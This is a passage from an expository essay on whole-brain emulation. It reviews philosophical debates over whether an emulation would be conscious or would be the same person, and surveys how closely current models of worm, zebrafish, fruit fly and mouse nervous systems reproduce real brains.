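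Chalmers tries to break this stand-off with a thought experiment. He wants to show that two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. A functional organization consists of a number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. The argument assumes the opposite and looks for trouble:

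1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person has the same organization but no experiences, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. They replace a second, then a third, until no neurons remain. The organization never changes, so neither does the behaviour.
3. The person had vivid experiences at the start and has none at the end. Either they vanished at a single replacement, or they faded.
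4. If they vanished, swapping one neuron for one chip could turn a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature has a break like that.
5. If they faded, then somewhere in the middle there is a man at a basketball game who sees only tepid pink and insists that the players' shirts are bright red. He is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
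6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon copy probably has experiences after all.

A second version concerns what the experiences are like. In it, surgeons install a silicon duplicate of up to a tenth of someone's brain, with a switch between the duplicate and the original tissue. If the silicon produced blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch would change the colour the person saw when looking at an apple without the person ever noticing, which Chalmers finds even harder to believe.

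He doesn't call either argument a proof. He notes that somebody could in principle carry out the switching experiment, but that we already know the subject will report that nothing changed. A subject whose experience had changed would report the same thing.

In Searle's version of the replacement, which Chalmers quotes, the patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies, convincingly, that a new thought such as "I can't see" needs something in the brain to correspond to it, and the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

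Block's objections are harder to dismiss. According to Seth, Block thinks the argument begs the question, because if consciousness does depend on the material, replacing the material would affect it, and the patient might not notice. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports a related complaint about the man at the basketball game. Chalmers counts him as fully rational because his organization is intact. But his ability to judge his own experiences has failed completely, and one can call this healthy only by assuming functionalism.

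Mogensen also offers a way to avoid both the vanishing and the fading. Suppose that a vivid experience is one particular pattern of activity across a whole brain. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, so the patient never has a duller experience. But it gradually becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity, and there is no exact number of chips at which it stops counting. In the middle of the series there would be no fact about whether the patient was conscious. This is strange but consistent, and Chalmers's argument does not rule it out.

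Others doubt that the chips could exist. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at a huge number of places. Chalmers replies that if chips cannot do what neurons do, the result is not a functional duplicate and his principle does not apply. This reply protects the principle but makes it less useful, because it supports the consciousness of an emulation only if the emulation has the brain's organization.

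### Integrated information theory

Most people expect an emulation to run on an ordinary computer, rather than on hardware with a chip for every neuron. The neurons would be numbers in memory, which a few processors fetch and update in turn. Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that this difference determines whether the emulation is conscious.

The neuroscientist Tononi developed integrated information theory, which starts from features of experience that its supporters consider self-evident and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them. One such feature is integration: someone who sees the word HONEYMOON has one experience of the whole word, not separate experiences of HONEY and MOON. The physical counterpart is a system whose parts affect one another in such a way that treating them as separate would miss some of the system's causes and effects. A number called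 Φ (phi) measures how much would be missed. According to the theory, experience exists wherever Φ reaches a maximum, and the pattern of causes and effects there determines what the experience is like.

This pattern belongs to the hardware, not to the program. A computer's transistors have the same connections whether it is simulating a brain or running a spreadsheet. Tononi and Koch conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analyzed a computer simulating a simple network of on-off elements. The computer does everything the network does, but its causal structure is fundamentally different, so the theory does not assign it the same experience.

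*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives a similar example with three devices that count coins equally well but differ in their internal causal structure. It also argues that a network without feedback loops cannot be conscious, although it could in principle reproduce any behaviour of a conscious system.

That makes the theory very hard to test for emulations. Its supporters can compare its predictions with what patients report after sleep, anaesthesia or brain damage. But a brain and its emulation would give the same reports, so no report could confirm that only the brain was conscious. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) argues that if someone accepts Φ as the right translation of the theory's starting assumptions, no experimental result can disprove the theory to them, because the theory itself determines how to interpret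 the result.

It isn't certain that integrated information theory rules out conscious computers. Applying it means examining every possible subsystem, at every level of abstraction, and keeping those with the largest Φ. According to Campero and colleagues, Chalmers has publicly asked why no part of an ordinary computer would then qualify as conscious.

Under integrated information theory (IIT), a silicon machine could be conscious if it had a separate physical circuit for each neuron, connected in the same loops as the brain. The same emulation might therefore be conscious on that machine and almost unconscious on a supercomputer, while giving identical answers on both.

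This exposes IIT to its own version of the gradual replacement argument, which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) pursues. Engineers could let two circuits share a processor, then four, until one processor ran them all. According to IIT, consciousness would shrink to almost nothing during this process while the machine went on describing its experiences in the same words. Supporters of IIT accept this because they think consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. Anyone who found the man at the basketball game unbelievable will find this hard to accept too.

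### Biological naturalism

Searle held that conscious states are higher-level features of the brain's biology, a position he called biological naturalism. Seth uses the same name for a slightly different claim, that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all are.

Both compare a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. Seth explains that simulating something produces the real thing only if that thing is a kind of computation. A simulated calculation is a calculation, but simulated digestion doesn't digest food. The storm comparison doesn't show whether consciousness is more like calculation or digestion. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) argues that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organization, then a computer that physically has this organization is conscious, even if its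 owners call it a simulation. Anyone who denies this has to name the relevant structure that the computer lacks.

Kanai and Ma do not think matching behaviour is enough. A giant table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs would match the brain's behaviour with none of its internal mechanisms. They also require the machine's internal parts to respond to interference as the brain's parts do, which is close to what separates an emulation from a simulation, and its states to be real divisions in the machine, not just labels an observer applies. They don't claim that today's computers meet these conditions.

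Seth tries to identify the missing structure. He starts from the idea that the brain perceives by predicting what is causing its sensory signals and correcting the prediction when the signals don't fit. Many of its predictions are about the inside of the body, and they serve more to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits than to discover what is there. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like. Single cells must regulate themselves too, and they constantly rebuild the material they are made of. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Seth therefore sees no dividing line between the brain's software and its living matter. A computer has nothing comparable, because it does not have to keep itself in existence.

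The biology gives good reason to expect emulation to be difficult, but it is weaker evidence that feeling requires life. A modeller could include the chemistry that triggers those protective spikes. Seth can correctly answer that simulated chemistry keeps nothing alive, but he then needs a further reason to think that real self-maintenance produces experience. Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists often don't make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

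Seth admits that his case may be "wrong altogether". He also allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation could be intelligent, because intelligence is about what a system does. A biological naturalist can therefore expect emulations to work and still deny that they would feel anything.

### McGinn and the limits of human minds

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people may never understand how brains produce experience. He thought that some ordinary property of the brain, nothing supernatural, explains consciousness, but that human minds cannot form the concept of it, just as a rat's mind cannot form concepts that are easy for us. Introspection tells us about our experiences without revealing any neurons, and we can't see experiences by observing a brain. McGinn thought that neither source could give us the concept that connects the two.

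McGinn's view is more pessimistic than the "explanatory gap" that many philosophers accept. Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* describes the gap this way: we have no idea now how an experience could be the same thing as a pattern of neural activity, but we might one day acquire the concepts we need. McGinn's view is also narrower than the claim that the link between brain and experience is unknowable in principle, since a different kind of mind might understand it easily. An accurate emulation of a human brain would share our limits, so it would not be such a mind.

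Tononi and Koch partly agree with McGinn. They concede that explaining experience may be impossible for anyone who starts with the brain, so they start with experience instead. But they still need a step from experience to physical structure, and critics can question that step.

Even if McGinn is right about explanation, people might still be able to tell who is conscious, just as they knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they knew why. Doctors could find patterns of brain activity that reliably accompany experience in people, and use them to check whether patients who cannot speak are conscious. But an emulation would show a simulated version of such a pattern, and without an explanation of why the pattern accompanies experience, nobody could say whether the simulated version does too.

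### Could a copy of the wiring lack motives?

Mandelbaum asks whether a copy would have feelings, and argues that a copy without them might also be useless, because it would not want anything. He is criticizing uploads made from a connectome alone, which he takes to be the popular version of the proposal.

He first distinguishes beliefs from experiences. A state could hardly be a belief if perception never caused it, it never served as a premise in reasoning, and it never combined with a motive to produce an action. So beliefs seem to be defined by their roles, and the wiring might preserve them. The experience of seeing green does not seem to be defined this way.

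Whether the wiring also preserves experience depends on the theory of consciousness. Mandelbaum considers three:

- On higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it.
- On global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech.
- On the biological theory, which Block defends, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of neurons, including the way they exchange information between electrical and chemical forms.

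A copy could be conscious on either of the first two theories, but not on Block's unless it had the right biology.

Block's main evidence comes from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When asked for as many letters as possible, they could report only three or four. But when Sperling cued one row after the letters had disappeared, they could report three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. They seem to have seen all twelve letters, though they could report only a few. If so, experience contains more than a person can access, and being conscious is not the same as being available for report.

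This is suggestive, but a defender of the workspace theory can reply that every row was available until the cue picked one. Even if Sperling's result refuted two functional theories, another could be true. For example, consciousness might depend on feedback loops within the visual areas, which a computer could reproduce. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious candidate.

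His other evidence is chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone influence aggression, and drugs can make people sleepy, excited or calm, probably without changing the connectome. So Mandelbaum thinks optimists must either accept the biological theory or remain functionalists and locate the relevant functions below the level of neurons, which makes a scan much harder.

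Finally, he argues that an upload without feelings might have no desires, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires, it would not do anything on its own initiative. It might not even have beliefs, since part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to cause actions. Some philosophers add that a belief has to matter to the believer, so that contrary evidence hurts. Uploads without feelings, desires or beliefs would be "giant calculators" that nobody understood or knew how to direct.

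### Hanson's reply and a rejoinder

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a future economy of emulations, replied to Mandelbaum in the blog post *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. Hanson agrees that nobody knows whether emulations would be conscious and that a more detailed scan would take more work, but he says people in the field have known both for decades. Most of them never expected the wiring alone to be enough.

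Hanson rejects the claim about motives. He defines an emulation as a device with the same input-output behaviour as the original brain. Employers could therefore hire it, train it and reward it as they would the original person. They already do this with human employees without knowing whether those employees have real motives or only act as if they did.

One commenter, who reports having been Mandelbaum's PhD student, objects that Hanson has misread the paper. The commenter reconstructs the argument in this way:

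1. If people experience more than they can access, experience does not depend on the connectome alone.
2. There is good evidence that they do.
3. So experience does not depend on the connectome alone.
4. The kind of motivation that gets people to work requires experience.
5. So a copy of the connectome alone would lack that motivation.

On this reading, Mandelbaum never supposed the copy would behave like the original. He asks, for instance, whether a "sickly sloth" could be a copy of someone bursting with energy, and a sloth would behave differently from that person. The commenter thinks Mandelbaum's argument probably fails anyway, but that Hanson has refuted a different argument.

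The commenter is right about the sloth. But Mandelbaum also considers the case in which the biological theory is true only of experience and the wiring captures the rest of the mind, and Hanson's reply does apply to that case. The disagreement largely disappears once we specify what the copy contains. If it lacks the chemistry that makes people energetic or eager, it will behave differently from the original. It is then a failed emulation, which its builders could discover by watching it sit idle. If it contains everything that affects behaviour, whatever makes the original get up and go to work will have the same effect on the copy, whether or not we call it a desire.

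Mandelbaum's argument is therefore an objection to uploading a wiring diagram alone. It doesn't show that an accurate emulation would do nothing, and it leaves open whether one would feel anything.

### Would the copy be the same person?

Even a conscious copy might be a new person rather than the one who was scanned. Two copies made from the same scan would have equally good claims to be the original, and both claims can't be true.

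The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that being the same person may consist only of psychological continuity, such as memories and intentions that connect one day to the next. On that view, a good copy might have everything that matters. *Replication Ethics* allows that Parfit may be right given what we know now, but warns that later discoveries could change people's minds, as happened with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people could reasonably have thought that when a mother had had several partners, her child's father was simply whoever accepted the role and was accepted in it. Genetics revealed a further fact that many people care about, though it did not force anyone to abandon the older idea. A future theory of consciousness might likewise reveal something that makes an emulation seem more, or less, like a continuation of the original. Asking the copy who it is would not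 help, because it would sincerely give the original's name either way.

### Six researchers at MIT

Neuroscientists who work on these problems are also divided. In 2026 MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research interviewed two of its professors, a postdoctoral fellow and three doctoral students for *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

Of the two professors, Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. She points to early studies that combine wiring data with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with current knowledge, though he adds "never say never". He thinks even a complete map of the brain's neurons and their interactions would not easily explain why we feel things as we do. Seth hopes this mystery will disappear as biologists explain more, as the mystery of life did.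 Jasanoff doubts the comparison, because consciousness does not seem reducible to simpler things the way digestion or life does.

The younger researchers disagree as well. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student with Fiete, thinks people might one day achieve emulation if consciousness depends mostly on how the brain's functions are organized. But she worries about a procedure that copies the person while the original dies. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral fellow in the same laboratory, accepts that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious but remains sceptical. She says that no existing theory gives us reason to trust any measurement of consciousness, and that a measurement that worked for human brains might not work for machines. She also thinks a person is a body as much as a set of thoughts.

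Jeffrey Brown and Davy Deng, doctoral students who work on brain mapping and digital brains, spoke mostly about what data a model needs. Brown also warned that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency to build a digital model that is not really "them". The views of six people from one institute may not be representative, but better observations of the brain seem unlikely to settle their disagreements. Fiete and Lienkaemper disagree even though they work in the same laboratory and know the same evidence about neurons.

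### Which goals depend on the answer?

A generic emulation that helps scientists study epilepsy, or an individual one that keeps a particular engineer's skills, could succeed whether or not it had experiences. The theories above give no reason to expect a conscious and an unconscious emulation to differ in any measurement of behaviour or neural activity. Consciousness matters to these projects for a moral reason: researchers who want a brain they can experiment on freely would have to consider that it might suffer, and its complaints would not establish whether it did.

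The doubts matter most to people who hope to survive as an emulation, because they need it to be conscious and to be them, as well as to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a working human emulation is 60 per cent likely to be feasible, that such an emulation would have a 50 per cent chance of being conscious, and that a conscious one would have a 50 per cent chance of being the original person. The chance that survival by emulation is feasible is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Building a working human emulation would raise the first number to 100 per cent, but would not by itself show whether the other two should change.

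## What have models of small nervous systems shown so far?

The most direct way to find out whether emulation is feasible is to try it on an animal with few neurons. Researchers have built models of a worm, a young fish, a fly and parts of a mouse's brain, and have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. None of these is a faithful emulation, but some predict a surprising amount from wiring alone. When they fail, it is sometimes clear which missing biological detail caused the failure.

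### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has roughly 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of slicing worms and tracing neurons by hand. The diagram showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass electric current directly from one cell to another. It combined pieces of several worms, but laboratories have since mapped about ten individuals.

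Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. The most complete attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in their 2025 survey is BAAIWorm, published in 2024. Its developers modelled 136 neurons, dividing each into compartments less than two micrometres long and including 14 types of ion channel. They connected these neurons to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. When the developers removed its synapses or gap junctions, it could no longer move forward properly, so the body's mechanics alone do not account for its normal movement.

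BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. Its developers compared only five model neurons with electrical recordings and set the parameters of the others according to their functional groups. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Many wrong settings could produce a similar resemblance, as the crab and lobster circuits showed. BAAIWorm also has not reproduced how real worms sleep, search for lost food or learn to avoid the smell of food that has made them ill.

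An experiment on living worms provides the best evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons one at a time and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not travel as the wiring diagram predicts. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the neuron has no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes any.

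The forty years without a worm emulation are weaker evidence. Nobody could control a worm's neurons with light until 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any species. The worm may also be an unusually difficult case. Most of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on chemicals that act outside synapses.

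### The zebrafish larva

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can film nearly all of its brain while it is alive. Until recently, they had no complete wiring diagram of that brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people were still correcting the first one in September 2025.

Modellers have therefore worked on parts of the problem. One group mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of a fish, including those that hold the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the number of synapses between each pair. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, even though the recordings came from 20 other fish. This is good evidence that synapse counts contain information about function, though only for one simple task.

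Another group built simZFish, a virtual larva with two cameras for eyes and a body in seven segments. Like a real larva, it swims to hold its place when the scene around it moves. The group also put its controller in a robot, which held its position in flowing water. But each unit of the controller represents the average activity of many neurons, and the group inferred the connections from recordings and behaviour, not from a map of the wiring.

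A third project did not use the wiring. Its developers trained a neural network on two hours of film of about 70,000 neurons in one larval fish, to predict the next frames of brain activity. Its predictions were worse for frames further ahead, and training it on two other fish first did not help. The team is also mapping the wiring of the filmed fish's brain. Modellers should eventually have both wiring and activity for most of the brain of a single vertebrate, which nobody has had before.

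### The fruit fly's brain

The strongest results so far come from the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues describe the best-known model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). It includes more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from one female fly, and treats every neuron as the same simple device. Let v be a neuron's voltage, v₀ its resting value and g the input that it is receiving. Then

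**τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g**  and  **τₛ dg/dt = −g**

The first equation makes the voltage follow the input and otherwise leak back to rest, over about τₘ = 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input fade over about τₛ = 5 milliseconds. If the voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron spikes and resets. The spike changes g in each neuron it connects to by

**± n × w**

where n is the number of synapses between the two cells. The sign is plus if the first neuron's predicted transmitter excites and minus if it inhibits. The last number, w, is the strength of one synapse and is the same throughout the brain.

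Shiu and colleagues adjusted only w, setting it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then switched on other sensory neurons in the model and noted which cells responded. They checked these predictions by comparing them with films of neural activity in living flies, silencing neurons to see whether the behaviour stopped, and activating neurons with light to see whether it started.

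According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 per cent of 164 predictions from Shiu and colleagues' model were correct. One prediction was that a little-understood class of taste neurons suppresses feeding. The model has only one adjustable number, so Shiu and colleagues could not have fitted it to that many results. Most of its success must therefore come from the wiring and the transmitters.

However, the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, where only a few steps lead from a sensor to a muscle. The model also has no activity until somebody stimulates it, while a living brain is always active. It does not include gap junctions, learning or hunger.

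### Giving the fly a body

A fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, contains the neurons that move its legs and wings. Early brain models did not include it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and cord of one female fly together. The map appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September, Google and the Janelia research campus released one for a male fly, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented to the public in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*.

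Videos of virtual flies have drawn far more attention than the maps, and they are easy to misread. In the demonstration that Eon Systems published in March 2026, a fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its brain is Shiu's model, which influences the body through a few neurons that the company chose by hand. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands from its brain to its nerve cord. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company admits that the fly's visual system is "somewhat decorative", because it barely affects what the fly does.

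Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues answered with a "digital sphinx", a virtual animal in which a network based on a worm's wiring controlled a fly's body (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). A worm has no legs, so the walking must have come from the part they had trained. Training might also explain the behavior of any other virtual animal with a trained part, including the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), where the fly's wiring serves as the layout of a network that learns to move the body. After the male map came out, people posted videos of a fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the creator had overtrained the model on a single track and that it hardly used its visual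 input.

A better test uses no training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated the female fly's brain and nerve cord with Shiu's settings. They chose 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. They also ran every test on a scrambled network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Seven pathways passed, meaning that they worked in the real network, failed in the scrambled one and did what they do in the animal.

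One of the failures came from connections missing from the map. In a living fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump drives the jumping muscle's motor neuron mainly through electrical connections called gap junctions, which the map does not record. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons. By the equations above, about 160 synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire, so the signal died out in the model. When Minnick and colleagues added an electrical connection by hand, the pathway worked.

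The model's response to smell was wrong in a different way. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the cells that store memories of smells. In the model, an odour activated 68 per cent of them, and they kept firing after it had gone. The researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15 per cent of what the map implied. This excess activity resembles the runaway activity that many small errors in the same direction could cause in an emulated human brain.

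Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a virtual body, where it reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources hidden behind walls, compared with 18 per cent for the scrambled network. This looked like the first complex behaviour to come from untrained wiring.

The fly's navigation probably didn't come from the network's wiring. In November 2026, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt the experiment. The body contained a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell, which turns the fly towards it. The network supplied only one number to this rule, for how attractive the smell was. With the rule switched off, the fly found 1.9 sources on average, no more than by wandering at random. With the number fixed at "attractive", a normal network found 23.5 sources, a scrambled one 22.9 and one with the smell-memory centre removed 24.8. The rebuilt fly never matched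 the original score, so the two systems differ somewhat, but the rebuilt fly's navigation clearly came from the hand-written rule.

Muñoz Arias also tested what the male and female wiring could do without such help:

- Sugar on the mouthparts extended the feeding tube in every run.
- When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and it still did so with almost every kind of artificial muscle or motor in place of the fly's own.
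- Single legs produced a stepping rhythm, though only in a version of the model that used average firing rates instead of spikes.
- The fly could not stand, and its six legs never coordinated into a walk.
- In free flight it tipped over within a quarter of a second, unless a trained controller took over.

Missing brain areas are unlikely to explain the failure to walk. The model includes the whole nerve cord, and two studies reported in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* indicate that real flies can walk without a head. More likely explanations are that synapse counts are a poor measure of synaptic strength, that the missing gap junctions and chemical signals matter, or that the virtual body moves differently from a real one. Muñoz Arias considers all three possible.

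A team at Janelia is combining the wiring with machine learning instead. At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, it presented a model that links the nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles, according to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). When the team prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of neurons that adjust its gait became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. This result is more convincing than a lifelike video because it compares neural activity in the model with neural activity in the animal.

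### Mice and humans

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped more than a small fraction of its brain. The largest detailed map that Zanichelli and colleagues report covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked about 1,700 of its output fibres. The map is unusually valuable because the same project had filmed roughly 75,000 neurons in that mouse before it died.

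The Allen Institute's model of the visual cortex, published in 2020, has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. Its developers estimated the connections from many experiments because they had no map to copy. In response to moving stripes, the model's neurons fired at about the right rates and preferred the right directions, and later experiments confirmed some of its predictions. But the model did not reproduce how electric current flows through the layers of the cortex, and researchers had to change its connection strengths and add feedback from other areas. The Blue Brain Project built a larger model of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons, and also had to infer the wiring.

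A different kind of model, published in 2025, predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex very well. It is an artificial neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings made while mice watched films, and it predicted how neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data. Nothing in the network corresponds to the mouse's wiring, so it is a simulation and not an emulation.

Human-scale simulations such as CerebroSim, which has 86 billion simulated neurons, test computers rather than knowledge about brains. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains some 16,000 cells, and by 2025 people had fully checked 104 of its neurons. Shiu's fly model is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than CerebroSim, but neuroscientists have learned far more from it about how a particular brain works.

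### Why nobody has recorded a whole brain

To correct a model's errors, researchers need to know what the real neurons do, but they have yet to catch every spike from even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The obstacles differ from animal to animal, as these figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show:

| Animal | Neurons | Widest recording | Images per second | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
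| Worm | 300 | About 150 | 1.7 | The body bends, so neurons are hard to follow |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80,000 | 1 | Scanning the whole brain takes too long |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Nearly the whole brain, but without separating all the cells | 28 | Air-filled breathing tubes scatter light |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 2 | Light reaches only 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep |

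Most of these recordings use glowing proteins that respond to calcium and are too slow to separate the spikes in many cells. Some zebrafish neurons fire 40 to 50 times a second, so at one image per second, dozens of spikes merge into one measurement.

Newer proteins respond directly to voltage and are fast enough, but they are dim, and a microscope that takes 200 images a second has at most a two-hundredth of a second to collect light for each one. Researchers have used these proteins to record about 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva, or up to a third of its brain, fast enough to capture spikes, but in only one fish. Electrodes can record a few thousand cells at most.

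Better microscopes may well make recordings fast enough in fish and flies. This is much harder in mice, because the light has to pass through far more tissue. Speed is not the only problem. Worm neurons mostly don't spike, so slow recordings lose less, yet researchers still record only about half of the neurons.

### Learning and chemical signals

The data for modelling learning are even scarcer. A map shows each synapse at one moment but not how experience changes it. Researchers could film the same animal for weeks before mapping it, but whole-brain recordings usually last minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on how synapses change in the zebrafish.

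Chemical signals are also hard to measure because electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, and molecules that drift between cells do not follow the wiring. Biologists have made glowing sensors for about half a dozen signalling chemicals in zebrafish, whose brains contain more than a hundred neuropeptides. Chemists have identified at least 500 peptides in mice. To include all of these in a model, researchers would have to guess where most of them act and how strongly.

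Minnick and colleagues added one kind of learning to their simulated fly. When the fly smelled an odour and received a dopamine signal, a rule weakened certain synapses, and the fly then turned away from the odour instead of towards it. Real flies learn in a similar way. But the researchers took the rule from earlier experiments, and the change in behaviour depended on the same single number that steered the fly in the navigation test.

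### How close are the best models?

Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation, and call a model that meets them a "minimal brain emulation". Their list matches Schons's requirements. The table below compares the most detailed worm model with the 2026 fly models that simulate the brain and nerve cord without training.

| Requirement | BAAIWorm | Whole-nervous-system flies |
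|---|---|---|
| Complete, verified wiring | No: 136 of 300 neurons | Nearly, but without most gap junctions |
| Neurons from the whole body | 45 per cent | Nearly all of the brain and nerve cord |
| Varied cell types | Partly: five measured neurons guide the rest | No: neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit |
| Synapses that change, appear and disappear | No learning shown | None, or one added rule |
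| Neurons divided into compartments | Yes | No |
| Interacting chemical signals | No | No |

Another requirement is microsecond time resolution, but Muñoz Arias calculated the fly's neurons only every tenth of a millisecond. No model comes close to meeting the whole list. The worm model simulates neurons in detail but includes too few of them, while the fly models include almost all the neurons but simulate each one very crudely.

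The list is questionable because it assumes an answer to the problem of scale separation. Nobody has shown that a model must divide neurons into several compartments to behave like a fly. If a simpler model walked, flew, learned and responded to interference as a real fly does, it would be odd to reject it for missing an item on the list. A model could also meet every requirement and still be wrong, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. The stronger reason to say that nobody has emulated a fly is that the models fail at things flies do all the time.

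### What would a fly tell us about people?

The fly model got 91 per cent of its tests right, even though its neurons were identical and it had only one adjustable number. It should not have predicted much if a brain's function depended mainly on the exact arrangement of its molecules. The result suggests that much of what matters, at least for simple behaviours, is visible at the level of neurons and synapses, though the worm experiment shows that some of it is not.

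This is more encouraging for a generic emulation than for a copy of one person. In one test, Muñoz Arias swapped connections between neurons of the same type, so that each type still connected to the right types but individual cells had the wrong partners. The feeding response persisted. All flies share that response, so it makes sense that it doesn't depend on the details of one fly's wiring. A person's memories are not shared in this way, and may depend on which individual cells are connected, which is what this test scrambled.

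A fly emulation that passed every test would be real evidence that human emulation is feasible, because flies and people both have neurons that spike, synapses that change and many of the same transmitters. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and nobody expects to record most of them. Biologists can also correct a fly model by testing thousands of nearly identical flies, but they could not correct a model of one particular person this way.

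The invented worlds from earlier illustrate how much a faithful emulation of a fly might change the probability of a barrier to human emulation. Suppose 500 of 1,000 possible worlds contain such a barrier. In 200 of those, it affects every nervous system, perhaps because no usable level of detail exists. In the other 300, it affects only large brains, perhaps because nobody can ever measure enough of one. A faithful fly emulation would rule out only the first 200, leaving 800 worlds, 300 of which have a barrier. The probability of a barrier would therefore fall from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent.

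## Why does knowing that something may be possible not tell us when it will happen?

Evidence about barriers, such as a faithful fly emulation, changes only the first factor in the two-factor formula. Even with that evidence, we wouldn't know whether to expect a human emulation in thirty years or three hundred. To estimate a date, a forecaster also has to guess how quickly people will learn things that nobody knows yet, and some philosophers have argued that nobody can do this rationally.

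### Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch

Karl Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the view that scientific laws let us predict the future of society. He thought Marxists held this view. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
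3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step is the controversial one. Popper argues that if we could predict what scientists will know in 2100, we would know it now, and it would no longer be future knowledge.

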